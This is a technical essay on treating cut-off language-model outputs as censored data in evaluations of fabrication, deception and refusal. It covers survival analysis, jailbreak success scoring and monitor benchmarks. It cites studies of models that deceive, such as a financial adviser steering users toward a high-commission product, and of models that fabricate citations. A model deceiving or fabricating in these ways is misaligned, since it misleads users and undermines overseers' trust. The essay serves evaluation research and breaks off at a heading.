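# Truncated generations as censored observations in honesty and fabrication evaluations

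## How a generation ends and what a cut-off output still tells an evaluator

Honesty evaluations of large language models measure how often a model invents facts, misleads its reader or declines a request. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, and then people or a second model read the outputs for the behaviour in question. Long outputs take time and money, so the evaluator usually sets a length cap at which generation stops, whether or not the model has finished. Some outputs therefore break off in the middle. If such an output contains no invented fact, the model might still have invented one had it continued.

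Statisticians call an observation of this kind right-censored. Such observations are common in medicine, where a study often ends while many of its patients are still alive. Statisticians handle them with survival analysis, which at its simplest requires two facts about each patient: how long the study followed the patient, and whether the patient died in that time. For a model's output, the corresponding facts are how far the evaluator could read and whether the behaviour had appeared by then. To establish them, the evaluator first has to know why the output stopped.

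### Why a model stops writing

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the result back in. The vocabulary includes a special end-of-text token, and the output ends naturally when the software picks it.

The output may reach the cap or fill the context window before the model finishes. The context window is the fixed number of tokens that a model can process at once, and Nagpal (2025) points out in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length* that the prompt and output share it. With a window of 512 tokens, a prompt of 400 leaves room for 112 tokens of output, while a prompt of 50 leaves room for 462. Outputs in one evaluation can therefore break off at quite different lengths even when the window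 is the same.

Model providers' APIs return a stop reason with each response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Chat* reference and Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* divide the cases differently.

| What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model emitted its end-of-text token | end_turn | stop | STOP |
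| The text matched a stop sequence | stop_sequence | stop | STOP |
| The output reached the cap | max_tokens | length | MAX_TOKENS |
| The context window filled up | model_context_window_exceeded | no separate value | no separate value |
| The model called a tool | tool_use | tool_calls | no separate value |
| A classifier or filter intervened | refusal | content_filter | SAFETY, RECITATION, BLOCKLIST and others |

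A stop sequence is a preset string, such as "END", at which the software halts generation. Two of the three providers report such a halt with the same value as a natural end, so an evaluator who uses stop sequences with them cannot tell from the field alone whether the model had finished. The simplest remedy is to avoid stop sequences.

Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden tokens before they answer. OpenAI counts those tokens toward the cap, so generation can stop before the model has written any visible text. Its newer Responses interface reports the same stop reason whether the response reached the cap or filled the context window. The company suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together when starting out. A response that breaks off during the hidden reasoning leaves an evaluator no visible text to assess, so it does not count as a clean answer.

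Generation pauses when the model calls a tool, such as a web search or a calculator, and resumes after a program runs the tool and returns the result. Anthropic also has a stop reason, pause_turn, for when a loop of tool calls on its own servers reaches its limit, which is ten rounds by default. In both cases the evaluator should join the pieces into one output, because a fabrication is as likely to come after a search as before it, and perhaps more likely if the search found nothing.

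The word "refusal" covers two different events. In Anthropic's list, it means that a safety classifier, a separate system that screens requests and responses, stopped the response. A model can also decline in its own words, in which case the output usually ends naturally. OpenAI provides a separate field for these model-generated refusals, which are the only kind that reflects the behaviour most evaluations are meant to measure. A classifier stop is an outside interruption, and because it depends on content, it can bias an estimate in ways that a fixed cap does not.

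### Fabrication, deception and refusal

Fabrication is a narrower category than error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs its judge models to flag a text if any statement in it presents an invented entity, event, source, study or quotation as established fact. A wrong date for a real treaty is classed as factual contradiction instead, because a reader can check it against the historical record. *HAD* (2025), which builds hallucination detectors on a detailed taxonomy, uses a similar definition that counts an invented quotation from a real person as fabrication and exempts creative fiction.

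Deception requires more than a false statement, but researchers disagree about how much more. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) surveys definitions based on purpose or belief, such as communicating something that one does not believe to be true, but does not assume that a model has beliefs. Its own definition uses what an observer can see in the output, namely falsified information, strategically misleading reasoning and a failure to acknowledge uncertainty. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) are stricter. They exclude ordinary mistakes, openly labelled fiction and deceptions that the model considered in its reasoning and then abandoned, and under them a contradiction alone is not proof. Applied to the same outputs, the first definition would probably yield more events than the second, and some of them would occur earlier in the output.

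A model refuses when it declines to do some or all of what the prompt asks. It may decline in the first sentence, or complete four parts of a task and decline the fifth.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models decline or make something up when asked for code that cannot exist, such as an implementation of an algorithm nobody ever devised. Some responses were coherent deliberations of up to 78,000 characters, and in several of them the model said it would now write its final response just as it reached the output limit. An evaluator cannot tell from the text whether the model would have honestly refused or invented an algorithm.

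### Three outputs and the terms they illustrate

In a hypothetical example, a model answering legal questions produces three outputs under a cap of 1,000 tokens. Output A cites a nonexistent court case at token 300. Output B ends naturally at token 700 and contains no fabrication. Output C contains no fabrication before the cap stops it at token 1,000.

The onset of a behaviour is the position where it first appears, so A's onset is at token 300, even if ten more invented cases follow. The clock measures position. According to *A Framework for Investigating Event Occurrence*, which follows Singer and Willett's 2003 textbook on longitudinal data, an analyst must decide what event to look for, when the clock starts and what unit it uses. The clock should start when every case could still have the event and none has had it, which here is the start of the output.

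Tokens are only one possible unit. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, counted conversation turns until a model under pressure from the user gave its first wrong answer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) counts the outputs sampled from the same prompt until an unsafe one appears. If an unsafe output appears once in a million samples and the budget is ten samples, the budget will almost always run out first.

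An output is at risk at a given position if the model is still writing it and the behaviour has not yet appeared. At token 200 all three outputs are at risk. After token 300 only B and C are, and after token 700 only C is.

The hazard is the probability that the behaviour begins in the next stretch of text, given that the output is still at risk. If T is the stretch in which the onset falls, then for stretch t

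h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t).

The survival curve S(t) is the probability that the behaviour has not appeared by the end of stretch t. To get through t stretches without it, an output has to get through each in turn, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Li and colleagues use the same two formulas, treating each turn as a stretch, and *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) sets out the same approach for medical data. If the three outputs are divided into stretches of 100 tokens, A's fabrication begins in the third stretch. All three outputs were at risk in that stretch and one fabricated, so the estimated hazard is one third and the estimated survival curve drops from 1 to two thirds.

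Three outputs are far too few for a usable estimate, but the formula shows how much a cap can matter. Suppose a model's true hazard is 5 percent per 100 tokens throughout and, for simplicity, that it never ends an output by itself. About 23 percent of its outputs will contain a fabrication by token 500, about 40 percent by token 1,000, and about 64 percent by token 2,000. Doubling the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens would therefore raise the measured rate from 40 to 64 percent, even though the model is the same.

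### What the cut-off output contributes

Output C is right-censored because the evaluator saw no fabrication up to a known position and could not observe anything after it. Suresh and colleagues record two numbers for each case: the earlier of the event time and the censoring time, and an indicator that is 1 if the event came first and 0 otherwise. That gives 300 and 1 for A, and 1,000 and 0 for C. B needs a separate code because it ended naturally, leaving no further text in which a fabrication could occur.

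A cut-off output is censored only if the behaviour has not appeared before the cut. If it has appeared, the output is an observed event, whatever the stop reason. For example, if A had also run until the cap stopped it at token 1,000, it would have the same stop reason as C, but its onset at token 300 would still be visible. An evaluation script that excludes every response marked max_tokens before anyone reads it will discard real fabrications.

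Output C still carries information. An abstract on *Survival Analysis* for psychologists notes that censored cases show how long some subjects can go without the event. How much information C carries depends on its length. An output has a 60 percent chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without a fabrication if the model's hazard is 5 percent per 100 tokens, and a 90 percent chance if it is 1 percent. C therefore favours the lower hazard by a factor of about 1.5. If the cap had stopped C at token 100, the factor would have been only 1.04. Output A, where fabrication began in the third 100 tokens, favours the higher hazard by a factor of about 4.6.

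C might or might not have fabricated had it continued. The textbook chapter distinguishes censored cases that will have the event after observation stops from those that never will, and notes that the analyst cannot tell them apart. Medical tutorials sometimes describe only the first kind. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, write that for a censored observation the event will happen at some later, unobserved time. This is true when the event is death, but many truncated outputs would have finished without fabricating. If A, B and C had all run to their natural ends, either one third or two thirds of them would have fabricated, and the data do not show which.

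Published studies of language models already use the term "right-censored", but not always for the same situation. Li and colleagues followed conversations for eight turns and treated those still correct at the end as right-censored, which fits well because the user could have kept pressing. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) had agents choose at each of 20 steps between taking a small reward and waiting for a larger one, over 84,540 runs. The paper treated every agent that waited to the end as right-censored at step 20. But those agents had collected the larger reward and the game was over, so there was no step 21 at which they could have given in. The label suits a question about how long agents would wait in a longer game, but the outcome of those runs was fully known for the game as played.

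### Whether and when

Survival analysis distinguishes whether a behaviour appears in an output from when it appears, which a single percentage cannot do. Suppose two models would each fabricate in 40 of 100 outputs if every output ran to its natural end. The first model's fabrications all begin within the first 200 tokens, and none of the second's begin before token 1,200. Under a cap of 1,000 tokens, the evaluator finds 40 fabrications from the first model and none from the second. Both figures are correct counts of outputs that fabricate by token 1,000, but the second is far too low as an estimate of how many would ever fabricate.

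An evaluator can ask when fabrications begin or whether they ever begin, and which question matters depends on how people will use the model. What happens after token 1,200 matters to someone who commissions long research reports, but not to someone who wants answers of a few sentences. Li and colleagues make a related complaint that static benchmark scores do not distinguish a model that gives way at the first mild challenge from one that fails only after many turns. The two questions also need different data. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, an evaluator can see in detail when fabrications begin within that span, but to learn whether they ever begin, the evaluator has to see some outputs through to the end or make assumptions about the unseen text.

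### Truncation means something else in statistics

Engineers call an output that hits its cap truncated, and Anthropic's documentation uses the word throughout, but statisticians use it differently. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* (Henrich and Klauer, 2026) explains the difference with psychology experiments in which participants must respond before a deadline. The data are censored if the researchers record how many trials ran past the deadline, and truncated if they drop those trials without keeping a count. A statistician would therefore call an engineer's truncated output censored, as long as the evaluator keeps it in the data set.

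True truncation removes much of the information about how often a model fabricates. Suppose an evaluator has only a file of user-reported fabrications, all from the first 1,000 tokens, and no count of the outputs without one. Henrich and Klauer's formula for such data divides the probability of each observed value by the probability that a value falls within the limit. With a hazard of 5 percent per 100 tokens, the chance that a fabrication in the file began in the third 100 tokens is 11.2 percent. With a hazard of 1 percent, it is 10.3 percent. An onset there therefore favours the higher hazard by a factor of only about 1.1, compared with 4.6 in a complete data set, and a model that fabricates rarely looks almost the same as one that fabricates often.

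A dataset can also leave out cases that failed before observation began, which statisticians call left truncation. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* describes a fleet of power transformers observed since 1980. Units that failed earlier are absent from the records, which makes the fleet look more durable than it was. Li and colleagues did something similar on purpose. They wanted to know when pressure from a user changes a right answer, so they kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. A model that gets half of its first answers wrong could therefore still have an excellent survival curve in their study.

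## How evaluators now treat cut-off outputs, and the error each treatment makes

A single fabrication rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats outputs like C, which reached the cap before any fabrication appeared. Published evaluations count such outputs as clean, count them as failures, drop them, or run the model again with a higher cap.

Readers often cannot tell which choice an evaluator made. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 safety evaluations of AI agents, which are models that act over several steps. An agent's budget of steps or tool calls works like a cap on length. In 79 of the evaluations, Bouke found no distinction between an agent that ran out of budget and one that failed. Ten made the distinction fully and ten in part. Some of the 79 never mention the matter, so their teams may have recorded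 the distinction in unpublished data. Bouke also read only 67 of the evaluations in full. Even so, the count would have to be badly wrong for clear reporting to be the norm. Only 26 evaluations released full or partial step-by-step records that outsiders could use to redo the calculation, and only three of those separated an exhausted budget from a failure.

Omitting the truncation rate can hide many cut-off outputs. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reproduces an earlier study that limited a model's written reasoning to 512 tokens and gave no truncation rate. In the reproduction, that limit cut off 45.0 percent of the reference chains for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

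### One hundred outputs under two caps

A hypothetical data set of 100 outputs shows how much the treatments' results can differ. Half the outputs are capped at 1,000 tokens and half at 2,000. The table tracks each output until its first fabrication, natural end or cap, whichever comes first.

| Tokens | At risk at the start | First fabrications | Clean natural ends | Cut off without a fabrication |
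|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 501–1,000 | 80 | 16 | 8 | 28 |
| 1,001–1,500 | 28 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 1,501–2,000 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | | 40 | 25 | 35 |

Of 100 outputs, 40 contained a fabrication, 25 finished without one, and 35 were cut off before any fabrication appeared. The evaluator does not know how those 35 would have turned out. Counting them as clean gives a fabrication rate of 40 percent. Dropping them gives 40 out of 65, or 62 percent, and counting them as fabrications gives 75 percent.

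The same table shows what lower caps would have produced, because the evaluator could read every output up to token 1,000 or its natural end.

| | Cap of 500 for all | Cap of 1,000 for all | Caps of 1,000 and 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications seen | 10 | 26 | 40 |
| Clean natural ends | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| Cut off without a fabrication | 80 | 56 | 35 |
| Rate with cut-offs counted as clean | 10% | 26% | 40% |
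| Rate with cut-offs dropped | 50% | 59% | 62% |
| Rate with cut-offs counted as fabrications | 90% | 82% | 75% |

### Counting cut-offs as clean

An evaluator whose judge checks only the available text for fabrications counts cut-off outputs as free of fabrication by default if none has appeared yet. If the judge is accurate, the measured fabrication rate cannot exceed the share of outputs that would fabricate by their natural end. It is too low by the share of outputs that would have fabricated only after the cutoff.

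With a single cap of 1,000 tokens, 26 percent is still the correct share for that length. The 40 percent from the mixed caps does not describe any one length. It is too high for the first 1,000 tokens and probably too low for the first 2,000, since 28 outputs could not run past 1,000.

A well-known example comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, defined an attack's success rate as

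ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(x_i), y).

Here f_T(x_i) is the first T tokens of the model's response to test prompt x_i, and N is the number of prompts. The classifier c returns 1 if those tokens exhibit the harmful behaviour y and 0 otherwise. The benchmark sets T at 512, so a response that would have become harmful at token 600 counts as safe.

Mazeika and colleagues fixed T because earlier papers had each chosen their own value. They found that the choice could change the success rate by up to 30 percent under the string-matching scorers then in use, which made comparing rates across papers meaningless.

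### The dispute over length in jailbreak scoring

The success rates in that test fell as the outputs got longer, whereas the fabrication rate in the example rises with the cap. The fall is odd because HarmBench has the model take the most probable token at every step, so a larger T only extends the same text. Anything harmful in the first 100 tokens is still there at token 500, so the share of outputs containing harmful content cannot fall as T grows. The scorers must have been measuring something other than this share, or measuring it inaccurately.

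Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, think judge error is a plausible cause, with error rates that vary with the length of the output. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the outputs from each. It nevertheless reports 60 percent for one system and 46 percent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on them. The same thing could happen between the short and long outputs of a single system.

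String matching may explain the effect of output length. The scorers mostly searched for stock refusal phrases and counted an attack as successful if they found none, and a longer output has more room for such a phrase. Sometimes the match is a mistake, as when a model writes out the harmful instructions and then adds that it cannot recommend following them. But a model may also begin to comply and then refuse before it has given any harmful information. If a small cap T cuts the output off before that refusal appears, the scorer wrongly counts the attack as successful. Reading a sample of outputs at several lengths would show how much each explanation contributes.

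Mazeika and colleagues replaced string matching with a classifier trained to detect the harmful behaviour. It agreed with human labels on 93 percent of a validation set, compared with 70 percent for string matching. It also counts a clear attempt as a success, so it can often classify an incomplete output.

Two years later, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that the field still had no agreed generation length. They argue for judging the complete response, up to the end-of-text token, because that is closest to what chatbot users receive. This would remove the cut-offs for any model that reliably finishes, but evaluators would still have to check the judge on long outputs, because it may become less accurate as outputs get longer.

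### Counting cut-offs as failures

Tests of skill usually count an unfinished answer as a failure, which can make a model look less able than it is. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 hard programming problems, five times each, with a cap of 128,000 tokens. A run failed if it had produced no valid code by the cap. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, reached the cap in 150 of its 500 runs. Most of those 150 already contained a complete solution, and only 35 of the 500 runs had no code. The model scored 66.8 percent with this cap and 70.0 percent with a cap of 250,000 tokens, so the lower cap reduced its score by 3.2 points.

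Counting a cut-off output as a failure can be justified in a test of skill, because a user who receives no code has nothing to run, whatever the reason. It is much harder to justify in an honesty evaluation, where it means recording a fabrication that nobody observed. In the running example, this raises the fabrication rate to 75 percent. An evaluator can make this error by accident if the scoring script has just two categories and gives "pass" only to finished, honest answers.

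Counting cut-off outputs as failures can also distort comparisons. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) compares agents that choose from a menu of 8 tools with agents that choose from 128. The share of episodes that hit the cap rose from 1.6 percent with the short menu to 13.6 percent with the long one, and 391 of the 411 long-menu episodes that hit it ended before the agent had called any tool. When all capped episodes are counted as failures, the long menu appears to lower scores by about 12 points. Among the 2,595 matched pairs in which neither episode hit the cap, it lowered them by 1.5 points, but this figure may not hold for all tasks, because those that fit under the cap with both menus may be the easier ones. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 18.1 points lower with the long menu although it hit the cap in only 0.7 percent of episodes, so its difficulty with long menus had little to do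 with the cap.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by recording how an output ended separately from whether its content was correct. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for quantities after hiding an outdated record from their stored context. A complete answer needed the right number, unit and format, and a natural end. Hiding the record led to the loss of 198 complete answers. In 103 of those cases, one of two Gemma models gave the full correct quantity but kept writing until it reached the 256-token limit. In the other 95, the units were wrong, vague or missing. A plain pass rate would have counted both groups as failures, although only the second had a mistake in the answer.

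Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, keep the failure rule but split the score into two factors:

P(correct) = P(finished) × P(correct | finished).

On the reasoning benchmark CogniLoad, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished but often ran out of budget first, while many other models finished and gave wrong answers. Fabrication results can be split in a similar way, into the share of outputs with a known outcome and the share of those that contain fabrication. In the running example, these shares are 65 and 62 percent, so 40 percent of all outputs are known to contain fabrication. A reader who has both shares can work out the result of each of the three simple treatments.

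### Dropping cut-offs

Some measurements make no sense on unfinished text. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested whether models correctly open and close code blocks in Markdown, a plain-text formatting language. An output cut off inside a block leaves it unclosed even if the model was about to close it, so Lee and Kang excluded every output that stopped at the length limit. This removed 503 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 4,179 outputs (12 percent) but none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's scores are therefore based on a selected subset of its outputs, while the other two models' scores are based on all of theirs.

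The exclusions hardly affect the paper's main result. Lee and Kang excluded 312 of the 19,440 outputs in the main experiment, which covered nine models. They report that 38.0 percent of the remaining outputs had acceptable content but faulty block boundaries. Including the 312 would have put the figure between 37.4 and 39.0 percent. An exclusion rule that barely changes a pooled rate may still affect comparisons between models.

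Dropping can make a fabrication rate too high or too low. If q is the share of the 35 cut-off outputs that would eventually have fabricated, the true rate in the running example is

0.40 + 0.35q.

This equals the 62 percent obtained by dropping the cut-off outputs only if q is also 62 percent. If a model tends to fabricate early or not at all, most outputs that reach the cap would have stayed clean, so q is low and dropping them makes the rate too high. If the risk of fabrication instead grows with length, the cut-off outputs may be the most likely to contain fabrication if completed, in which case dropping them makes the rate too low.

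Dropping outputs by stop reason alone adds a second error, because it discards fabrications already in the text. If 20 of the 40 fabricating outputs had reached the token cap, the evaluator would keep 20 outputs that fabricated and 25 that finished without fabricating, and would report a fabrication rate of 44 percent.

Gao and colleagues' results illustrate both problems. When they scored only the runs that contained code, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose to 71.8 percent, above the 70.0 percent it reached with almost twice as many tokens. The same rescoring raised Claude Fable 5's score from 90.4 to 92.1 percent by removing nine runs without code, six of which were safety refusals. In an evaluation of refusals, that filter would have removed the behaviour being studied.

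### Running the model again with a higher cap

A higher cap replaces some of the missing text with real text. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested whether models resist sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false claim. Phi-4-reasoning-plus at first hit the cap in 95.7 percent of its trials, so nearly all the answers the judge read were unfinished. When they raised the cap and reran the test, the share fell to 8.1 percent.

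Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, used a rerun to check whether their token cap had affected which mathematics problems they selected, namely those that a small model solved in no more than 10 percent of attempts. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of truncated attempts from 9.6 to 3.2 percent. The sets selected under the two caps had an overlap of 0.90 (the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 0.88 for two runs at the same cap. The higher cap therefore changed the selection no more than sampling noise did. Without the repeat at the same cap, Chakma and colleagues could have mistaken that noise for an effect of length.

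How the evaluator reruns the outputs matters too. Suppose all 100 outputs in the running example had a cap of 1,000 tokens, which would leave 56 cut off. The evaluator replaces each of those 56 with a fresh output sampled from the same prompt under a higher cap. If the prompts are all alike, about 26 percent of the new outputs, or 15, will fabricate within the first 1,000 tokens. The number of outputs with a fabrication by token 1,000 then rises from 26 to about 41, although the model is the same. The count rises because the evaluator resampled only outputs that were clean so far and kept all those that had already fabricated.

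The evaluator can avoid this by continuing each cut-off text from where it stopped, or by rerunning all 100 prompts. Gao and colleagues instead ran Qwen3.8-27B with the 250,000-token cap and then cut the same runs back to 128,000 tokens, so any difference between the two scores is not due to the model writing different answers.

No practical token cap lets every output finish. With a cap of 250,000 tokens, 124 of Qwen3.8-27B's 500 runs still reached the limit, and in eight of them the model had become unstable and used every token without writing any code. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* describes a model whose reasoning was either short or very long. Of 50 chains, 22 finished within 750 tokens and 11 ran past 4,000. For such a model, raising the cap from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens would make the longest outputs use four times as many tokens and still leave more than a fifth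 of all outputs unfinished.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

An evaluator can also report the full range of rates that the unseen text allows. If none of the 35 cut-off outputs would ever have fabricated, the rate in the running example is 40 percent. If all of them would have, it is 75 percent. With n outputs, of which E fabricated and C were cut off before any fabrication, the bounds are

E/n and (E + C)/n.

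The distance between the bounds is C/n, the share of outputs with an unknown outcome. The bounds hold whatever the unseen text contains, provided the judge read the visible text correctly. They leave out sampling error, which would widen the range further with only 100 outputs.

When few outputs are cut off, the upper and lower bounds on a score may be all an evaluator needs. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how models reason about preferences, had 185 truncated responses out of 8,640. It reports each score with truncated responses counted as wrong, left out, and counted as right. The lowest and highest possible values are 2.14 points apart for plain accuracy. The gap is 3.33 points for a score based on pairs of tasks, because one missing response leaves the whole pair undecided.

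When two conditions are compared, the uncertainty from truncation in each adds up. *ToolBottleneckBench* puts the effect of the long menu between a loss of 13.9 points and a gain of 1.3. This range is 15.2 points wide, the sum of the two truncation rates, 13.6 and 1.6 percent. It includes zero, so without further assumptions the data do not show whether a long menu makes agents worse at the tasks.

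Wang and colleagues use a quicker check. For each of nine models on four kinds of task, they multiply the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between truncated and finished trials. They describe the product as an upper limit on the error that truncation could cause, which is more than the check can show. The product was below 0.04 in 35 of the 36 cases. The exception was Qwen3-30B-A3B on harmful requests, where 22.9 percent of trials hit the cap and the pass rate for those trials was 44 percentage points lower, giving a product of 0.10.

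A little algebra shows otherwise. Let r be the share of trials that hit the cap, p_c their pass rate as judged, and p_f the pass rate of the finished trials. The overall pass rate is r × p_c + (1 − r) × p_f, and it differs from p_f by

r × (p_f − p_c).

That is the product Wang and colleagues calculate, apart from its sign. It measures how far the pass rate moves when the evaluator drops the truncated trials. It is small whenever the judge passes truncated and finished trials at similar rates, even if its verdicts on the truncated ones are wrong. In the worst case, the unseen text would reverse every pass or every fail among the truncated trials, whichever group is larger, so the pass rate could move by at least half the truncated share, r/2. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a product of only 0.017, but it hit the cap in 14.0 percent of its harmful-request trials, so its pass rate could be wrong by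 7 points or more.

The bounds in the running example are 35 points apart, which is too wide to rank most models. But they use only the totals and ignore when each fabrication began. The table shows that 28 outputs continued past token 1,000, and that half of them had fabricated by token 2,000. This is evidence about whether the 28 outputs cut off at token 1,000 might have fabricated had they continued.

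## Defining the behaviour, its onset and the clock

To use that evidence, an evaluator needs to know where each fabrication began. In the table of 100 outputs, those positions were given. With real outputs, the evaluator has to decide which words count as the behaviour, find where they start, and choose a unit for measuring that position.

### Behaviours that a prefix can settle

A cut-off output is a prefix, the opening part of a text that the model never finished. For some behaviours, a prefix is enough to show that the behaviour occurred. A model that cites a court case that does not exist has fabricated a citation, whatever it writes later. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on false entities, such as names, dates and citations, partly because an entity has clear boundaries in the text and can be checked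 as soon as it appears. To check a claim, a checker has to wait for the end of the sentence.

Most refusals also become clear quickly. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), software compares the start of a model's answer with a list of known refusal openings after each token. "I" could begin a refusal or an ordinary answer, so the software keeps checking until the text matches an opening on the list, such as "I cannot help", or no longer could. This works for refusals that open an answer. If a model declines only a later part of a task, a judge has to read the whole output, and the onset is the first word of the refusal.

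Other behaviours depend on how sentences combine. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark for safety monitors. Its builders inspected an existing data set with a harm label on every token and found the labels noisy, because whether a word is harmful depends on its context. They instead give a judge model the first sentence, then the first two, then the first three, and so on until it judges a prefix unsafe. The onset is the start of the last sentence in that prefix. An evaluator could use the same method for misleading statements. The judge never sees what comes after the prefix, so it has the same information whether the output stopped there or continued.

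Labels made with hindsight lose that advantage. *LH-Deception* (2025) runs its deception auditor only after a long interaction ends. It cites evidence that people who judge lies turn by turn do barely better than chance, and that many deceptive strategies show only across a whole sequence. That is a good reason to audit whole conversations, but an auditor has less evidence when a conversation stops early. It might recognise a lie at turn 3 of a 20-turn conversation and miss the same lie in one that stopped at turn 5. The measured rate of deception would then rise with the cap even if the extra turns contained no lies. An evaluator can test for this by cutting some finished conversations short and auditing them again.

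### Deception that only the final message shows

A model's reasoning can point toward deception before the model has deceived anyone. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built five settings where the model has an incentive to deceive and software can detect the deception mechanically. In one, a financial adviser earns the highest commission on the product with the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. The adviser deceives by recommending that product, so the output contains no deceptive event until the recommendation appears.

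To find where the reasoning turned towards deception, Merrill and Srivastava cut it off after a given sentence and had the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that end in deception estimates the probability of deception from that point. They call a jump of more than 0.3 in this share from one sentence to the next a commitment juncture. With 50 continuations, the standard error is at most 0.07 for each share and 0.10 for the difference between two, so a jump of 0.3 is unlikely to be noise.

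Only 16.0 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive traces contained such a jump, compared with 58.2 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When a jump occurred, it came on average between 57 and 67 percent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. Many deceptive outputs therefore have no single sentence in the reasoning that an evaluator could call the onset.

If the evaluation concerns what the model tells its user, an output cut off during reasoning counts as censored before any visible text. It still counts as censored if 40 of 50 continuations from that point would deceive, because that share is a forecast, and recording it as an event would mix predicted deceptions with observed ones.

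An evaluator who also cares about deceptive plans can define them as a separate event with its own onset. In *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled the reasoning and the response separately in 600 scenarios. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.870 for reasoning and 0.836 for responses, but only 0.554 for responses about education. With separate labels, if the reasoning contains a plan to lie and the output then hits the cap, the plan is recorded as an observed event and the answer as censored.

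### Statements that the model takes back

A model may invent a case and two paragraphs later admit that it does not exist. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses two labels for such reversals. The step label records whether a sentence introduces wrong or unsupported information. The prefix label records whether the reasoning so far rests on such information, and it can return to clean if the model corrects itself. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the step label was positive for 13.7 percent of steps and the prefix label for 27.6 percent, so errors often continued to affect the reasoning after the sentence that introduced them.

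Basic survival analysis requires an event that cannot be undone. "The output has contained a fabrication by this position" qualifies because it remains true after a retraction, whereas "the output currently rests on a fabrication" can become false after one. Lu and colleagues also used the correctness of the final answer to guide their labels, which an evaluator cannot do for an output that never reached an answer.

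The simplest rule is to date the event at the first fabrication and record any retraction in a separate field. The coding scheme in *Features as Rewards* (2026) would suit this field. Its judge reads a model's response to a query about a doubtful entity and records whether the model maintained the statement, retracted it, or corrected it with a specific replacement.

Some evaluations instead measure whether the output leaves the reader with a false belief. The event is then a fabrication that remains uncorrected at the end of the output. A judge can confirm this only if the output ends naturally, so the outcome of a cut-off output is unknown even if the judge can see a fabrication in it.

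As a compromise, the evaluator might use a waiting period and count a fabrication only if the model does not retract it within the next 200 tokens. The evaluator should then date the event to the end of those 200 tokens. Output A, which cites a nonexistent case at token 300, would have its event at token 500. If the cap had stopped it at token 400, it would be censored there. Dating events to the fabrication itself would understate fabrication in the last 200 tokens before the cap, because the evaluator could never confirm fabrications there.

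### Tokens, claims, sentences or turns

Tokens are the natural default unit for the clock because the cap is set in tokens, the API returns a token count, and nobody has to judge where a token ends. But many tokens give a model no opportunity to fabricate. A model can fabricate in every line of a list of precedents, but it may have nothing to invent in a page of general advice about preparing for a hearing.

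Counting claims measures risk per opportunity, so it compares terse and wordy models more fairly. But it takes more work and judgement. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each requiring several searches, and two judges may divide the same sentence differently.

Sentences are easier to count and suit a judge that labels one prefix after another, but their length varies between models. In Merrill and Srivastava's data, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning averaged 44 sentences of 9.2 words, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's averaged 43 sentences of 14.5 words. Measured in sentences, the two are almost the same length, but the second has about 50% more words.

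Measuring time in turns works for behaviours that a user provokes, as in the study by Li and colleagues, but it is too coarse for a research report that the model writes in a single turn.

The evaluator should store onsets as token positions along with the full text, whatever unit the analysis uses, so that anyone can later work out which sentence or turn contains the onset. A record of "sentence 12" does not give the exact token. Changing the clock also changes the position at which each output was cut, which can introduce a bias covered in a later section.

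### The first reasoning token or the first visible one

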